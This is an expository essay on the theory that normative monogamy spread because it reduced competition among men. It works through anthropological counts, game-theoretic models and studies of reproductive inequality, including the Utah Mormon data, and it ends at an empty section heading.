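# Monogamous marriage as a restraint on competition among men

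## What is normative monogamy, and why is its spread a puzzle?

Monogamy is marriage to one spouse at a time. Polygyny is marriage in which a man may have more than one wife at the same time. Polyandry, in which a woman may have more than one husband, is rare. Most societies that anthropologists and historians have described permit polygyny, but most countries now ban it. Anderson and Bidner (2022), in *Integrating economic and evolutionary approaches to polygynous marriage*, estimate that about 2 per cent of the world's households practise it. It is still common in parts of West Africa. In the Gambia in 2019, more than a fifth of women of reproductive age were in polygynous unions (Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato, 2025, *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*).

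Normative monogamy is a rule, backed by law or social sanction, that nobody may have more than one spouse at a time. The term also covers the inheritance and divorce rules that support this limit, such as a law that denies an inheritance to children born outside the marriage. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) give an influential explanation of why so many societies adopted normative monogamy. They argue that it restrained male competition, meaning the rivalry among men for wives and for the status and wealth that attract wives, and that societies with less of this rivalry had less crime and prospered.

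### Marriage and mating

A marriage is a union that a community recognises. Other people have a say in it, which they don't in a couple's private attachment. According to Henrich and colleagues, marriage norms settle who may marry whom, how many spouses a person may have, who pays for the ritual, who keeps the children if a spouse dies and which children inherit. People who break the norms lose reputation or face a penalty.

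Mating concerns who has sex and children with whom, and it overlaps heavily with marriage. Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023) report in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* that in most closely studied populations, fewer than 10 per cent of children have a father from outside the recognised couple. But mating and marriage each sometimes occur without the other.

Greek and Roman law allowed every man, including rulers, only one wife. But a married man could legally have sex with his own slave women, even if they bore his children. The historian Walter Scheidel therefore distinguishes two kinds of monogamy in *A peculiar institution?* (2009). In the first, a husband has one wife but may keep lasting relationships with other women. In the second, husband and wife are, ideally, each other's only partners. Scheidel places Greece and Rome in the first group. Divorce loosens the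 limit further, since a man who remarries can have children with several wives without ever having two at once.

The Himba of Namibia show the opposite mismatch. Their marriage system is polygynous, but many Himba women openly keep partners outside marriage, so a man with several wives may not be the father of all their children. Ross and colleagues suggest that such practices may even out reproduction among men in societies that look very unequal when judged by marriages alone.

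A rule that limits how many wives a man can have usually does much less to limit his sex outside marriage. In a standard sample of preindustrial societies, only 23 per cent strongly condemned extramarital sex by husbands, while 89 per cent condemned it by wives.

A second gap lies between what a society permits and what most of its members do. In a society that permits polygyny, most marriages are usually monogamous. Ross and colleagues note that more than a fifth of men have two or more wives at a time in only 34 per cent of societies. Among foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, an average of 14 per cent of married men and 21 per cent of married women are in polygynous marriages. (The figure for women is higher because every polygynous husband has at least two wives.) A society is called polygynous because of its rules, whether one man in fifty or one in three has a second wife.

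### What the counts measure

Henrich and colleagues report that about 85 per cent of human societies have permitted polygyny. They take the figure from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database that the anthropologist George Murdock began publishing in 1962. Of the 1,231 societies in it with information on marriage, 588 had frequent polygyny, 453 had occasional polygyny, 186 were monogamous and four were polyandrous.

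Many of these societies split off from common ancestors, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If one polygynous people divides into ten, the nine extra entries in the database add very little information. Researchers therefore often use a smaller set, the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, whose compilers picked 186 well-documented societies with as little shared history as possible. (The larger database happens to contain the same number of monogamous societies.) The result hardly changes in the smaller set, where Gaddy and colleagues count 153 societies as polygynous (82 per cent), 31 as monogamous and two as polyandrous.

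All these counts treat each society as one unit, so a band of a few hundred foragers counts as much as an empire of millions. Most entries describe preindustrial life. The 85 per cent is therefore a share of societies, not of people, marriages or present-day countries. Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder (2009), in *Bateman's principles and human sex roles*, point out that most polygynous societies are small and most large societies are monogamous by rule, so most people alive today live under a monogamous system.

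The "monogamous" entries also need care. Scheidel objects that the coders put each society in a single category and often failed to distinguish between polygyny that was banned and polygyny that was merely rare. Ancient Egypt and Babylon appear in the database as monogamous, although their rulers kept many women. The anthropologist Douglas White tried to correct this by recoding the smaller sample for norms instead of practice. He found that 27 of 183 societies, about 15 per cent, prescribed monogamy, while another 32 preferred it but had some polygyny. White warned that even he might have coded some descriptions as rules, so Henrich and colleagues treat the 15 per cent as a probable upper limit. Because these errors mostly inflate the number of societies with a real rule, they do not undermine the basic claim that only a minority of societies had binding monogamy.

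### Monogamy by circumstance and monogamy by rule

Researchers call monogamy ecologically imposed when no man in a society is in a position to take a second wife. It occurs in small societies in harsh environments, where men differ little in wealth or rank, and where people may share food so thoroughly that no household builds up a surplus. Circumstances can also limit polygyny where it is allowed, as among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who hunt, forage and garden. Page and Hassan, in *Marriage types*, explain that few Tsimane men could support two families because gardening demands a great deal of male labour and men control little wealth.

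Monogamy is socially imposed when a rule maintains it even though some men could afford more wives. In 1979 the biologist Richard Alexander and his co-authors distinguished this from ecological monogamy. If a man suddenly became rich under ecological monogamy, he could marry again, and his neighbours might admire him for it. Under imposed monogamy, he would face a penalty or his second marriage would not be recognised.

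Scholars disagree about how strict a rule has to be to count as normative monogamy. Henrich and colleagues include societies in which nobles force monogamy on commoners but keep polygyny for themselves. Scheidel uses a separate term, socially imposed universal monogamy, for rules that also bind rulers and elites. The difference matters for any theory about competition among men, because a rule that exempts the nobility still lets men who reach the top have several wives.

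Henrich and colleagues' theory concerns only imposed monogamy. A foraging band in which nobody can feed a second family is not evidence for it, and neither the large database nor the small sample cleanly separates such bands from societies that ban polygyny. The distinction between imposed and unimposed monogamy is also disputed. According to a rival account based on inherited farmland, landowners had their own reasons to take only one wife, and the law may have ratified an existing habit.

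### The puzzle

Biologists developed the polygyny threshold model for birds. Applied to people, its standard form implies that the wider the gap between rich and poor men, the more polygyny there should be. Suppose one man owns a hundred cattle and another owns ten. A woman who becomes the rich man's second wife can count on fifty cattle, while the poor man's only wife has ten. If she needs cattle to raise children, she may do better in the shared marriage, and parents who arrange the match can make the same calculation.

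For a long stretch of history, as farming societies grew larger and more unequal, rulers from Tonga to China assembled harems of a hundred women or more. But the trend did not continue. In Scheidel's figures, monogamy appears in 6.5 per cent of advanced horticultural societies, which live by intensive gardening, and in 41.5 per cent of agrarian ones. In another tally, socially imposed monogamy appears in 46 per cent of larger states, against 11 per cent of bands and tribes. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* (2018), by Cody Ross and co-authors, calls this the polygyny paradox and observes that monogamy became predominant just as highly unequal farming populations replaced more equal ones.

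In Europe, too, economic inequality rose from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, while the rule of one wife, inherited from Greece and Rome through the Church, stayed in force. Other countries later adopted the rule. Japan began to legislate against polygyny in 1880, and Nepal banned it in 1963. Differences in wealth are now larger in absolute terms than ever before, yet the richest men in the richest countries have one wife each.

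The spread of normative monogamy is even more puzzling politically, because the rich and powerful men who had the most to gain from polygyny also had the most influence over law. Poor men had good reason to want a ban, but, as Anderson and Bidner observe, they generally lacked the power to impose one.

The puzzle may come partly from exaggerating what rich men gave up. Greek and Roman slave owners gave up extra wives but kept sexual access to other women, which is a much smaller sacrifice. Page and Hassan doubt that there is a paradox at all. The puzzle assumes that men with more wives have more surviving children. This is true in some places. Among the Arsi Oromo, farmers and herders in southern Ethiopia, each additional wife brought a man two more children on average. But the relationship is inconsistent across societies, and if extra wives often bring little benefit, it isn't surprising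 that men marry only one.

This is a good reason not to treat polygyny as every man's natural goal, but it does less to explain why a society would prohibit it. If no man wanted a second wife, nobody would need to punish men for taking one. The behaviour of most men may need no special explanation, but we still need to explain a rule that binds the few who would otherwise take more than one wife.

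### The theory as a chain of claims

Henrich and colleagues' explanation relies on two ideas from evolutionary theory. The first is reproductive skew, or inequality in the number of children that members of one sex have. Pregnancy and nursing limit how many children a woman can have, whereas a man can have more by having them with more women. When some men have many wives and others have none, the number of children per man can therefore range from zero to far more than any woman could have.

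The other idea is cultural group selection, in which a norm spreads because groups that hold it outcompete groups that don't, or are copied by them. A group with the norm may conquer others, or a poorer society may imitate a richer one. Nobody has to understand why the norm helps, and in principle it can spread even if it leaves powerful individuals worse off.

With these in hand, the theory runs as follows.

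1. *The rule makes men's prospects more equal.* No man can have two wives at once, so men differ less in how many wives they have and, according to the theory, in how many children.
2. *Fewer men stay unmarried, and the gain from rank shrinks.* Women who would have become second or third wives marry other men. In a worked example with twenty men, polygyny leaves eight without a wife and monogamy leaves none. The reward gradient, meaning how much more a man gains for each step up in rank, also becomes less steep, because a higher position no longer brings additional wives.
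3. *Men take fewer risks.* A man with no prospect of marriage has little to lose from a dangerous gamble. A man who has a family, or expects one, has reason to be patient.
4. *Crime and violence fall.* Fewer men rob, kill or rape, and fewer join raids to get wives or the wealth to pay for them.
5. *The society does better and the rule spreads.* Safer streets and roads encourage trade and long-term investment. The society grows richer or stronger than its rivals, which lose ground to it or copy it.

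Henrich and colleagues also expect monogamy to narrow the age gap between husbands and wives, lower fertility, reduce conflict within households and shift men's effort from seeking wives to raising children. They present the whole account as a hypothesis that later work might overturn.

Each link can hold or fail separately. For example, equal numbers of wives need not mean equal numbers of children. When Ross and colleagues compared 90 human populations, they did not find significantly lower reproductive skew among men where monogamy was mandatory. Researchers also dispute the link between polygyny and larger numbers of unmarried men. Gaddy and colleagues found no clear sign of it in census data. Deng (2026), in *Polygyny's marriage squeeze is real but temporary*, reanalysed much of the same data and concluded that polygyny delays men's marriages without preventing them. In *Reply to Deng*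 (2026), Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato answered that the effect depends on local demography and explains little violence.

Some parts of the theory can hold even if others fail. The psychological claim that marriage makes men less likely to commit crimes might be true even if polygyny creates few bachelors, contrary to the demographic claim. Even then, polygyny could still increase competition through the reward gradient, because married men who can add wives have a reason to keep competing.

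The final step is the hardest to test, because societies usually adopted monogamy along with much else. Michael Price compared 156 present-day states and found that the monogamous ones were richer, less corrupt and less authoritarian. Scheidel replies that such comparisons cannot show whether monogamy contributed to that success or merely accompanied it, since westernising countries adopted it together with other European institutions. Henrich and colleagues expect monogamy to be an advantage only among complex societies with extensive commerce, skilled trades and standing armies. They suggest that where groups compete by constant raiding, having many unmarried young men may help a group win, so polygyny could spread instead.

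## How could a limit on wives reduce competition among men?

Henrich and colleagues argue that men compete harder when some can have many wives, for two reasons. Men at the bottom become reckless because they expect to have no wife at all. Married men could still add many more wives by gaining power, so those near the top may take risks to get it.

The two mechanisms usually occur together and are easy to confuse. But a law could weaken one without weakening the other, and each requires different evidence.

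### Twenty men and twenty women

Henrich and colleagues illustrate how polygyny can leave some men without wives by imagining a society of 20 men and 20 women, in which the men range from unemployed school dropouts to chief executives. The highest-ranking man has four wives, the second has three, the next three have two each, the next seven have one each, and the remaining eight have none.

Polygyny on this scale is not extreme in the anthropological record. Seven of the 12 married men (58 per cent) have only one wife, yet 40 per cent of all the men are single. A man has to rank in the top 60 per cent to marry and in the top 25 per cent to have two wives.

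The opportunity for selection, I, puts a number on this inequality. It is the variance divided by the square of the mean. Biologists usually calculate it for children, but it works for wives too. The mean here is 20 wives divided by 20 men, or 1. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

(1 × 3² + 1 × 2² + 3 × 1² + 7 × 0² + 8 × 1²) / 20 = 24 / 20 = 1.2

Since the mean is 1, I is also 1.2. Under strict monogamy every man has exactly one wife, so the variance and I are both 0.

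The variance of 1.2 combines the effects of the two mechanisms. The 12 married men have 1.67 wives on average and the other eight have none. The gap between these two groups accounts for 0.67 of the variance, and differences among the married men account for the remaining 0.53. Exclusion therefore produces a little more than half of the inequality in this society. Finding every bachelor a wife without changing the large households would leave much of the rest in place.

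The example assumes equal numbers of marriageable men and women, which real polygynous societies often don't have.

### Why a man with nothing to lose gambles

Suppose a man can join a cattle raid. He has a one-in-five chance of coming home with enough cattle to marry, and a four-in-five chance of dying. Suppose also that he cares only about how many wives he ends up with.

A bachelor with no prospects will have no wife if he stays at home. If he joins a raid that gives him a one-in-five chance of a wife, he can expect 0.2 wives on average, so he goes. A man who is sure of one wife under monogamy should refuse, because he would still have only one wife if the raid succeeded and would lose everything if it failed. Even if the law allowed him a second wife, he would stay at home, because a one-in-five chance of two wives is worth 0.4 wives on average, which is less than the one he is sure of.

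This can be put more generally. Let *w* be the number of wives a man will have if he plays safe, *g* the number he would add by winning, and *p* his chance of winning. If losing leaves him with none, the gamble pays when

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *g*).

When a man is excluded from marriage, *w* is zero, so the right-hand side is also zero and any chance of winning is good enough. A steeper reward gradient means a larger *g*, which lowers the chance a man needs. A man with one wife who could win one more needs a chance above one in two. If he could win three more, he needs a chance above one in four, and if he could win a ruler's harem of 99, he needs only a chance above one in a hundred. Strict monogamy raises *w* to one for men who would have been excluded and cuts *g* to zero for every man who has a wife, so no chance of winning is good enough for a married man.

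Henrich and colleagues propose that natural selection shaped men to become more willing to take risks and less patient when they see signs of intense competition, so the theory doesn't require men to do this calculation themselves. They argue that, among our ancestors, the difference between having one long-term mate and having none was large enough to make desperate strategies worthwhile for men who would otherwise leave no children.

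However, this calculation exaggerates what a marriage law can do. A bachelor also has his life, his freedom and his relatives to think about. If a second wife adds fewer surviving children than the first, a married man will want better odds than the formula gives. Monogamy makes the gradient less steep but does not reduce *g* to zero, because high rank may still help a man marry the woman he prefers, remarry after a divorce or find lovers.

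Fighting over wives is also wasteful for the group. However hard the 20 men compete, there are still only 20 women, so one man's gain is another's loss. In *How Economics can Contribute to Evolutionary Perspectives on the Family* (2022), Anderson and Bidner point out that a rule against polygyny may let men put this effort to productive use. They also describe a model by Francesconi and co-authors in which unmarried men, who have no wives to guard, put more effort into pursuing other men's wives, and husbands respond by guarding more. Monogamy reduces both. This competition harms other households, which gives a society some reason to regulate marriage. Anderson and Bidner are less sure that quarrels between co-wives give it a reason, because the family may bear all the harm itself.

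### What tournaments can show about marriage

Economists have studied the same problem in tournaments, which are contests that pay people by rank. Their theory predicts that large gaps between prizes encourage risky strategies, especially among contestants who are losing. Leaders also have to take somewhat more risk, because they know their rivals will try almost anything to catch up. Henrich and colleagues cite supporting evidence from investment funds, golf, motor racing, distance running, basketball and poker.

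Fund managers show how people behave when they are behind. A fund's ranking affects how much new money investors put into it, and therefore the manager's pay. Studies by Chevalier and Ellison and by Brown, Harlow and Starks found that managers whose funds lagged behind similar funds at mid-year moved into riskier investments than managers who were doing well. Motor racing gives more direct evidence about the effect of gaps between prizes. Becker and Huselid found more accidents in races where these gaps were larger, and accidents happen when a driver's risky move fails.

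Nieken and Sliwka tested the idea in a laboratory. Players who were losing chose the risky option more often, while the leader's choice depended on the size of the lead. The pattern disappeared when the outcomes of the risky choices were highly correlated. A gamble that turns out the same way for both players can't change who is ahead, so the players apparently took risks in order to overtake their opponent.

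These findings support the psychology behind both mechanisms, but they are only indirect evidence about marriage. A fund manager who finishes last may still have a salary and has gambled mostly with other people's money, whereas a robber risks prison or death. Races with steep prizes may also have more accidents for other reasons. Most importantly, tournaments show how people behave once rank determines a reward, but not whether wives were the reward that men in polygynous societies fought for, or whether a man who wanted more wives would turn to violence instead of working harder, trading or moving away.

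Henrich and colleagues also cite research linking greater income inequality to more crime and violence across countries, American states and Chicago neighbourhoods. This fits the idea of a reward gradient. But the law limits men to one wife in every Chicago neighbourhood. If the link is causal, it is evidence that money and status can keep men fighting even when they cannot legally gain extra wives.

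### From seeking wives to raising children

A father can spend his time and wealth on the children he has or on finding another mate. His best choice depends on how sure he is that the children are his and how much he would gain from each option. If a rich man can't easily add wives, seeking another mate becomes less rewarding, so Henrich and colleagues predict that he will invest more in his children.

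They expect polygyny to reduce fathers' investment per child in three ways. Excluded men have no families to invest in. Men with many wives have to divide what they have among more children. And successful men divert effort from their children to getting another wife. Only the last of these is a change in how high-status men behave, and because it follows from the gradient rather than from exclusion, it would occur even if every poor man were married.

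Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that monogamous marriage increases fathers' investment. Their most suggestive evidence comes from nineteenth-century Mormons in the United States, whose church allowed polygyny at the time. Heath and Hadley compared 45 households headed by men from the richest 2 per cent of a community with 45 headed by married men from the poorest 16 per cent. The rich men had more children in total. But in the poor households an average of 6.9 children per wife survived to age 15, compared with 5.5 in the rich ones, even though the poor men had less than a tenth of the rich men's wealth.

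The difference was nearly as large among men who had only one or two wives, with 6.9 surviving children per wife for the poor men and 5.7 for the rich. This suggests that the difference didn't arise simply because rich men divided their resources among more wives, although they had 120 wives in total and the poor men had 63. Henrich and colleagues infer that the rich men were spending their resources on seeking more wives.

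That is a plausible reading, but nobody measured how these fathers spent their time or money. The number of surviving children per wife also depends on how many she bore, which could vary with her age at marriage or the length of the marriage. Because all these men lived under the same polygynous rules, the comparison suggests what a man may do when he can afford another wife, but not what he would have done if the law had forbidden it.

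### Could men evolve to compete less without a rule?

In *On the evolution of male competitiveness* (2021), the economist Ingela Alger asks when natural selection would favour men's eagerness to compete. She models a population in which every young man has a girlfriend and meets one randomly chosen rival. Each man either competes or surrenders, a tendency he inherits from his father. If both surrender, each marries his girlfriend. If at least one competes, the winner marries both women and the loser has no children.

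| | Rival surrenders | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Man surrenders** | Children with one wife | No children |
| **Man competes** | Children with two wives | Even chance of children with two wives or none |

How much a limit on wives reduces competition depends largely on whether a second wife gives a man more surviving children. Most models assume that she does. In Alger's model, parents must provide food, care and protection, and the man divides his time between food and protection. Food eaten by one child is lost to the others, whereas a wall around the village can protect them all. If the father mainly protects, he can have a second family with little harm to the first. If his children depend on the food he brings home, dividing it between two families may leave him with fewer surviving children than he would have had with one wife.

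In an invented example, a man raises four children with one wife and six with two. In a peaceful population, a rare competitor beats his rival and raises six children while most other men raise four, so competitiveness spreads. Once all men compete, each has an even chance of raising six children or none, so they average three, fewer than the four each raised when all were peaceful.

Now suppose that a man with two wives has only three surviving children. A rare competitor then has fewer children than his peaceful neighbours, who each raise four, so peace can last. But a population that starts out competitive stays competitive. The average man there has only 1.5 children, yet a lone peaceful man would lose to every rival and have none. The same environment can therefore support either a peaceful or a competitive population, depending on how it started.

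Peaceful men can still spread in a competitive population if rivals are often relatives. In small groups that few men leave, a peaceful man has a better than random chance of meeting another man who inherited the same tendency, and then both marry. Peaceful men can spread if that chance is greater than the average number of children a man has when all men compete, divided by the number he has with one wife. This threshold is 3 / 4, or 75 per cent, in the first example and 1.5 / 4, or about 38 per cent, in the second.

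Alger concludes that strong competitiveness is consistent with natural selection only under three conditions, all of which must hold together:

1. The environment is generous enough that fathers need to supply little or no food.
2. Competing does not cost the winner too much of his productive resources, for example through injury.
3. Competing men are not too closely related.

These conditions partly depend on one another. Without relatedness, universal competition is stable in every environment, as long as winners keep some resources. The first two conditions mainly determine whether a peaceful population can resist competitors and how much relatedness is needed to displace established ones.

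The model contains no marriage law and leaves out inherited wealth, infidelity and unequal numbers of men and women, but it is still relevant to what a law could achieve. In one version, women choose their husbands after the contest, and if the loser keeps enough property, one woman marries him instead of becoming a second wife. Every couple is then monogamous, but men who compete for property can still have the evolutionary advantage. This result depends on the strong assumption that a man who surrenders to a competitor has no children, even in this version. Even without that assumption, if men fight over both land and wives, a limit on wives still leaves them land to fight over.

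### Why rulers might limit their own wives

The men in Alger's model can't agree to stop competing, but rulers can make a law. Nils-Petter Lagerlöf's *Pacifying Monogamy* (2010) explains why they might make one that limits how many wives they themselves can have. In this model, an elite holds most of the resources and therefore attracts many of the women. The other men have a strong motive to rebel, because a successful rebellion would give them what the elite has. If the elite limits its members to fewer wives, rebellion becomes less attractive, and those members may leave more descendants than if they had kept large harems and risked losing everything.

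Under the earlier formula, a commoner with no wife will rebel at any odds. If the elite's restraint reduces exclusion and leaves him with one wife, and victory would bring him four, he will rebel only if his chance of winning is better than one in four. If the law also flattens the gradient by limiting the victor to two wives, his chance must be better than one in two.

*Pacifying Monogamy* predicts that an elite will limit polygyny more strictly if the limit would also bind whoever overthrew that elite. If the limit ended with the regime, rebels could still gain many wives by taking power. Lagerlöf speculates that the Church may have helped in Europe by making lasting limits possible. Anderson and Bidner suggest one way this could work, since a new ruling class may find it difficult to change the country's religion.

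In Anderson and Bidner's model, a single nobleman who gives up his extra wives won't prevent a revolt, because the rebels would still gain by seizing other noblemen's wives. The elite therefore needs a common rule. It may prefer to give up wives instead of land or money because rebels could use land and money to pay for a rebellion.

The model partly explains why powerful men would accept monogamy. Unlike the theory of Henrich and colleagues, it does not require competition between societies. The elite acts in its own interest in response to a threat from within its society. The model also predicts stricter limits in more unequal societies, whereas one would expect looser limits if polygyny simply rose with inequality. It shows that such a bargain could make sense, but not that any historical elite accepted monogamy for this reason.

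The bargain explanation may also overlook women's influence. In *From Polygyny to Serial Monogamy* (2015), de la Croix and Mariani model a society in which women's interests carry political weight too. When rich men are scarce, poor women would rather share one than marry a poor man, so they and the rich men support polygyny. As rich men become more numerous, poor women come to prefer having a husband to themselves. They then join poor men in supporting monogamy, which can be adopted without any threat of revolt.

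### How to tell exclusion from the gradient

Changing the 20-man example slightly shows where the two mechanisms diverge. Suppose a law caps wives at two, so the top man gives up two wives and the second man gives up one. If those three women become second wives of men who already have one, eight men now have two wives and four have one. The law has narrowed the gap between married men, but eight men are still single.

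If eight more women joined the original society and married the eight bachelors, nobody would be single, but the top man would still have four wives. A strictly monogamous society with eight more men than women would have eight bachelors and no polygyny.

| Society | Men without a wife | Most wives per man | I for wives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 8 of 20 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Limit of two wives | 8 of 20 | 2 | 0.8 |
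| Original with eight more women | 0 of 20 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Monogamy with eight more men | 8 of 28 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Strict monogamy, equal numbers | 0 of 20 | 1 | 0 |

If exclusion from marriage alone drives violence, a limit of two wives should have no effect when the number of bachelors stays the same. The limit should help if differences in how many wives men have also matter, since a man at the top would have less to gain. The question is also practical, because Islamic law limits a man to four wives. Henrich and colleagues count such limits as a partial restraint on polygyny.

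The monogamous society with too many men is a good test of whether exclusion from marriage leads to violence, because violence there can't be due to men collecting wives. The test is imperfect because rank may decide which 20 of the 28 men marry, in which case the gradient is still steep between having no wife and having one. Men who are already married, however, can't gain extra wives.

The mechanisms also differ in which men they predict will cause trouble. If exclusion is the cause, it should be single men of low rank, and they should calm down once they marry, however many wives their neighbours have. The gradient implies that married and prosperous men should go on taking risks wherever another wife is within reach. But violence among powerful men doesn't prove that they are fighting over wives, because brothers may also fight over their father's land. Krieger and Renner (2020), in *Polygyny,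 Inequality, and Social Unrest*, distinguish unrest among deprived men outside the elite from unrest caused by inequality within elite families, where dependent relatives may resent their share of the resources and the inheritance.

The distinction between exclusion and the gradient matters most if polygyny leaves few men single. Gaddy, Fortunato and Sear find in *Polygyny, Unmarried Men, and Civil War* that men in polygynous communities marry at higher rates than men in comparable monogamous ones. If that holds generally, exclusion can't explain much of the violence in polygynous societies, but the gradient still could. In the version of the example with 28 women, every man has a wife, yet a man with one could still hope to win three more. A ban on polygyny would remove that hope, so violence could fall even though polygyny had left no man single.

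## Does monogamous marriage make men's reproduction more equal?

Monogamous marriage makes men more equal in how many wives they have at one time, but not necessarily in how many children they have. The theory depends on the number of children becoming more equal too, because men are expected to compete less once rank brings fewer extra children.

### Utah after polygyny

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Utah, where many Mormons practised polygyny until the federal government forced their church to give it up. Moorad, Promislow and colleagues (2011), in *Mating system change reduces the strength of sexual selection*, studied Utahns born between 1830 and 1894. Almost 18 per cent of married men born in 1833 had several wives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the youngest men in the study.

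The researchers measured the effect on reproduction by comparing Im, the opportunity for selection among men, with If, the same quantity among women. When Im/If is 1, numbers of children are equally uneven in both sexes. The ratio was 2.4 at the start of the period and levelled off at 1.17 towards the end.

Henrich and colleagues describe this as a drop in competition among men of "more than eight times". They compare only the ratio's excess over 1, which shrank from 1.4 to 0.17. The ratio itself fell by about half, and Moorad and colleagues put the fall in the strength of sexual selection at 58 per cent. Subtracting 1 makes sense for measuring how much more unevenly men reproduce than women, but it makes the result very sensitive to small differences when the ratio is near 1. If the ratio had ended at 1.07 instead of 1.17, the same method would have given a twentyfold drop.

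The study's Bateman gradient, named after the biologist Angus Bateman, comes closer to the reward gradient. It is the number of additional children that go with each additional mate. Collins (2013), in *Sexual selection on the American frontier*, reports that it fell from 5.87 children to 1.92 for men. In the early years, men with several wives had children faster and for longer, and the two advantages mattered about equally. By the end, most men with more than one wife had married them in succession. A later wife lengthened the period in which a man had children, but he had them at a slower rate.

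These figures don't isolate the effect of the rule. Men who attracted more wives were probably richer or healthier too, which may account for some of the 5.87 children. Utah was a frontier territory, and it also changed in other ways over these six decades. The transcontinental railway arrived in 1869, and couples gradually began to limit births. Live Science's *Polygamy Good for Men, Bad for Women* quotes Michael Wade, who co-wrote the study, as saying that "nothing else changes" in this population, which is hard to accept. Henrich and colleagues are more careful, and grant that many other historical processes were under way.

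Birth control can move Im/If towards 1 without making men's reproduction more equal. When some couples limit births and others don't, family size varies more for both husbands and wives. Suppose Im is 1.2 and If is 0.5, a ratio of 2.4. If birth control adds 0.5 to both, the ratio drops to 1.7, even though men's reproduction has become less equal.

Even so, polygyny nearly vanished and the advantage of an extra mate shrank with it, so the direction of the Utah result is believable. Gaddy and colleagues found that in 1880 a smaller share of men were unmarried in Mormon counties than in the rest of the West, which suggests that Mormon men's reproduction was unequal more because of large households than because men were excluded from marriage.

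### A comparison of 18 societies

Henrich and colleagues support the Utah result with a comparison of 18 populations, six with normative monogamy and 12 without. The figures come from *Bateman's principles and human sex roles*, by Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder. Henrich and colleagues conclude that the opportunity for competition over mates is 6.4 times greater without a monogamy norm, again comparing only the excess over 1.

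| Comparison | Im/If without the norm | Im/If with the norm | Ratio between the two | Ratio between the excesses over 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Utah, early and late | 2.40 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 8.2 |
| 18 populations | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.85 | 6.4 |

Three of the populations in the group of 12 are serially monogamous rather than polygynous, meaning that people have one spouse at a time but often divorce and remarry. They are the Pimbwe of Tanzania, the Dobe !Kung of Botswana and the Ache of Paraguay. The Ache have the highest ratio of all, 5.16, but that figure comes from only 48 men and 25 women. It raises the average for the serially monogamous populations to 2.68, above the 2.04 average for the nine polygynous ones.

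The published ratios also have an arithmetical problem, because most of them match the variance divided by the mean, while the standard formula divides by the square of the mean. For Arabs in Chad, the standard formula gives about 1.8 instead of the published 2.28. Across all 18 populations, it gives averages of about 1.2 with the norm and 2.0 without it, and the multiple of 6.4 falls to between four and five. The nine polygynous populations alone average about 1.6.

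A gap remains after these corrections, and Brown and her co-authors found a statistically significant difference between the monogamous and polygynous groups. But the groups overlap a good deal. Monogamous nineteenth-century Sweden, for example, had a higher ratio than the polygynous Yomut Turkmen of Iran, among whom women's reproduction was more uneven than men's.

More importantly, a ratio of men to women can't show how equal men are among themselves. Calculated from the published means and variances, the opportunity for selection among men alone averages about 1.0 in the six monogamous populations and 0.4 in the nine polygynous ones, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Without Sweden, the monogamous average falls to about 0.7, which is still higher than the polygynous average.

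This measure tends to be high wherever families are small, so it does not show that monogamy makes men less equal. If luck alone determined how many children each man had, the variance would equal the mean, and the measure (I) would equal 1 divided by the mean, which is 0.5 where men average two children and 0.1 where they average ten. Men in the monogamous populations averaged between 2.0 and 4.7 children, and those in the polygynous ones between 3.6 and 10.9. A fair comparison therefore has to allow for both luck and family size. Biologists also dispute whether such measures reflect actual selection on traits. Krakauer (2011) defends them while accepting some of the criticism.

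### Ninety populations and 49 other mammals

Ross and colleagues measured reproductive inequality with the multinomial index, M, which was built for this purpose. M is zero when children are distributed as they would be if everyone had the same chance of having each child. A positive value means that reproduction is more unequal than luck alone would make it. M also allows for older people having had more time to have children. They applied it to records of 80,223 people in 90 populations. Of these populations, 43 required monogamy, 33 tolerated polygyny but seldom practised it, and polygyny was normal in 14.

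Men's reproduction was not significantly more equal where monogamy was mandatory, but the gap between men's and women's inequality was smaller there than where polygyny was normal. The difference was 0.13 on a square-root scale of M, with an 89 per cent credible interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Much of it came from women, whose reproduction was more unequal under monogamy, by 0.11 on the same scale.

The earlier example of men with a hundred cattle and ten cattle shows how this could happen. Under polygyny, the rich man's two wives have fifty cattle each. Under monogamy, his only wife has all hundred, and the woman who would have been his second wife marries the poor man and has ten. If the number of surviving children depends on cattle, monogamy makes the two women less equal. It also leaves the rich man with far more surviving children than the poor man, because their wealth is as unequal as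 before.

Ross and colleagues give another reason why mandatory monogamy might make so little difference. In most societies that permit polygyny, either few men ever take a second wife or most men eventually do as they grow older. Either way, the number of children men have over their lifetimes doesn't differ very much. A young man with one wife and an old man with three look unequal in a single survey, but the young man may also have three wives by the time he is old.

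The three categories of marriage system are crude, and a finer measure gives the theory more support. In the 19 populations with data on how many women shared a husband, men's reproduction was more unequal where a larger proportion did. It was about as unequal in populations that banned polygyny as in those that allowed it but seldom practised it. A ban should therefore make men's reproduction more equal mainly where many women would otherwise share husbands.

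Page and Hassan go further and reject the claim that monogamy reduces differences in men's reproduction. They cite Brown and her co-authors, but Brown's team found that the ratio of men's variance to women's differed between the two kinds of society. The larger study by Ross and colleagues supports Page and Hassan's objection better, although the results from the 19 populations count against the strongest form of that objection.

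Compared with other mammals, men reproduce fairly equally even without a rule of monogamy. In the 14 human populations where polygyny was normal, reproduction was much more equal among men than among males in 41 polygynous mammal species, and the difference in inequality between the sexes was also much smaller. Ross and colleagues offer three explanations for this small sex difference: institutions that support monogamy, the limited extent of polygyny where people practise it, and above all children's heavy dependence on care from both parents, which limits what a man gains from each extra wife. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* reaches a similar conclusion from 29 populations, where very rich men had fewer wives than their wealth alone would predict.

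Monogamy doesn't guarantee equality among other mammals either. In the eight monogamous species, reproduction among males was at least as unequal as in the polygynous ones. Many monogamous mammals depend on resources that only a few pairs control. Those pairs breed, and the rest have few offspring or none.

### Full siblings and half-siblings

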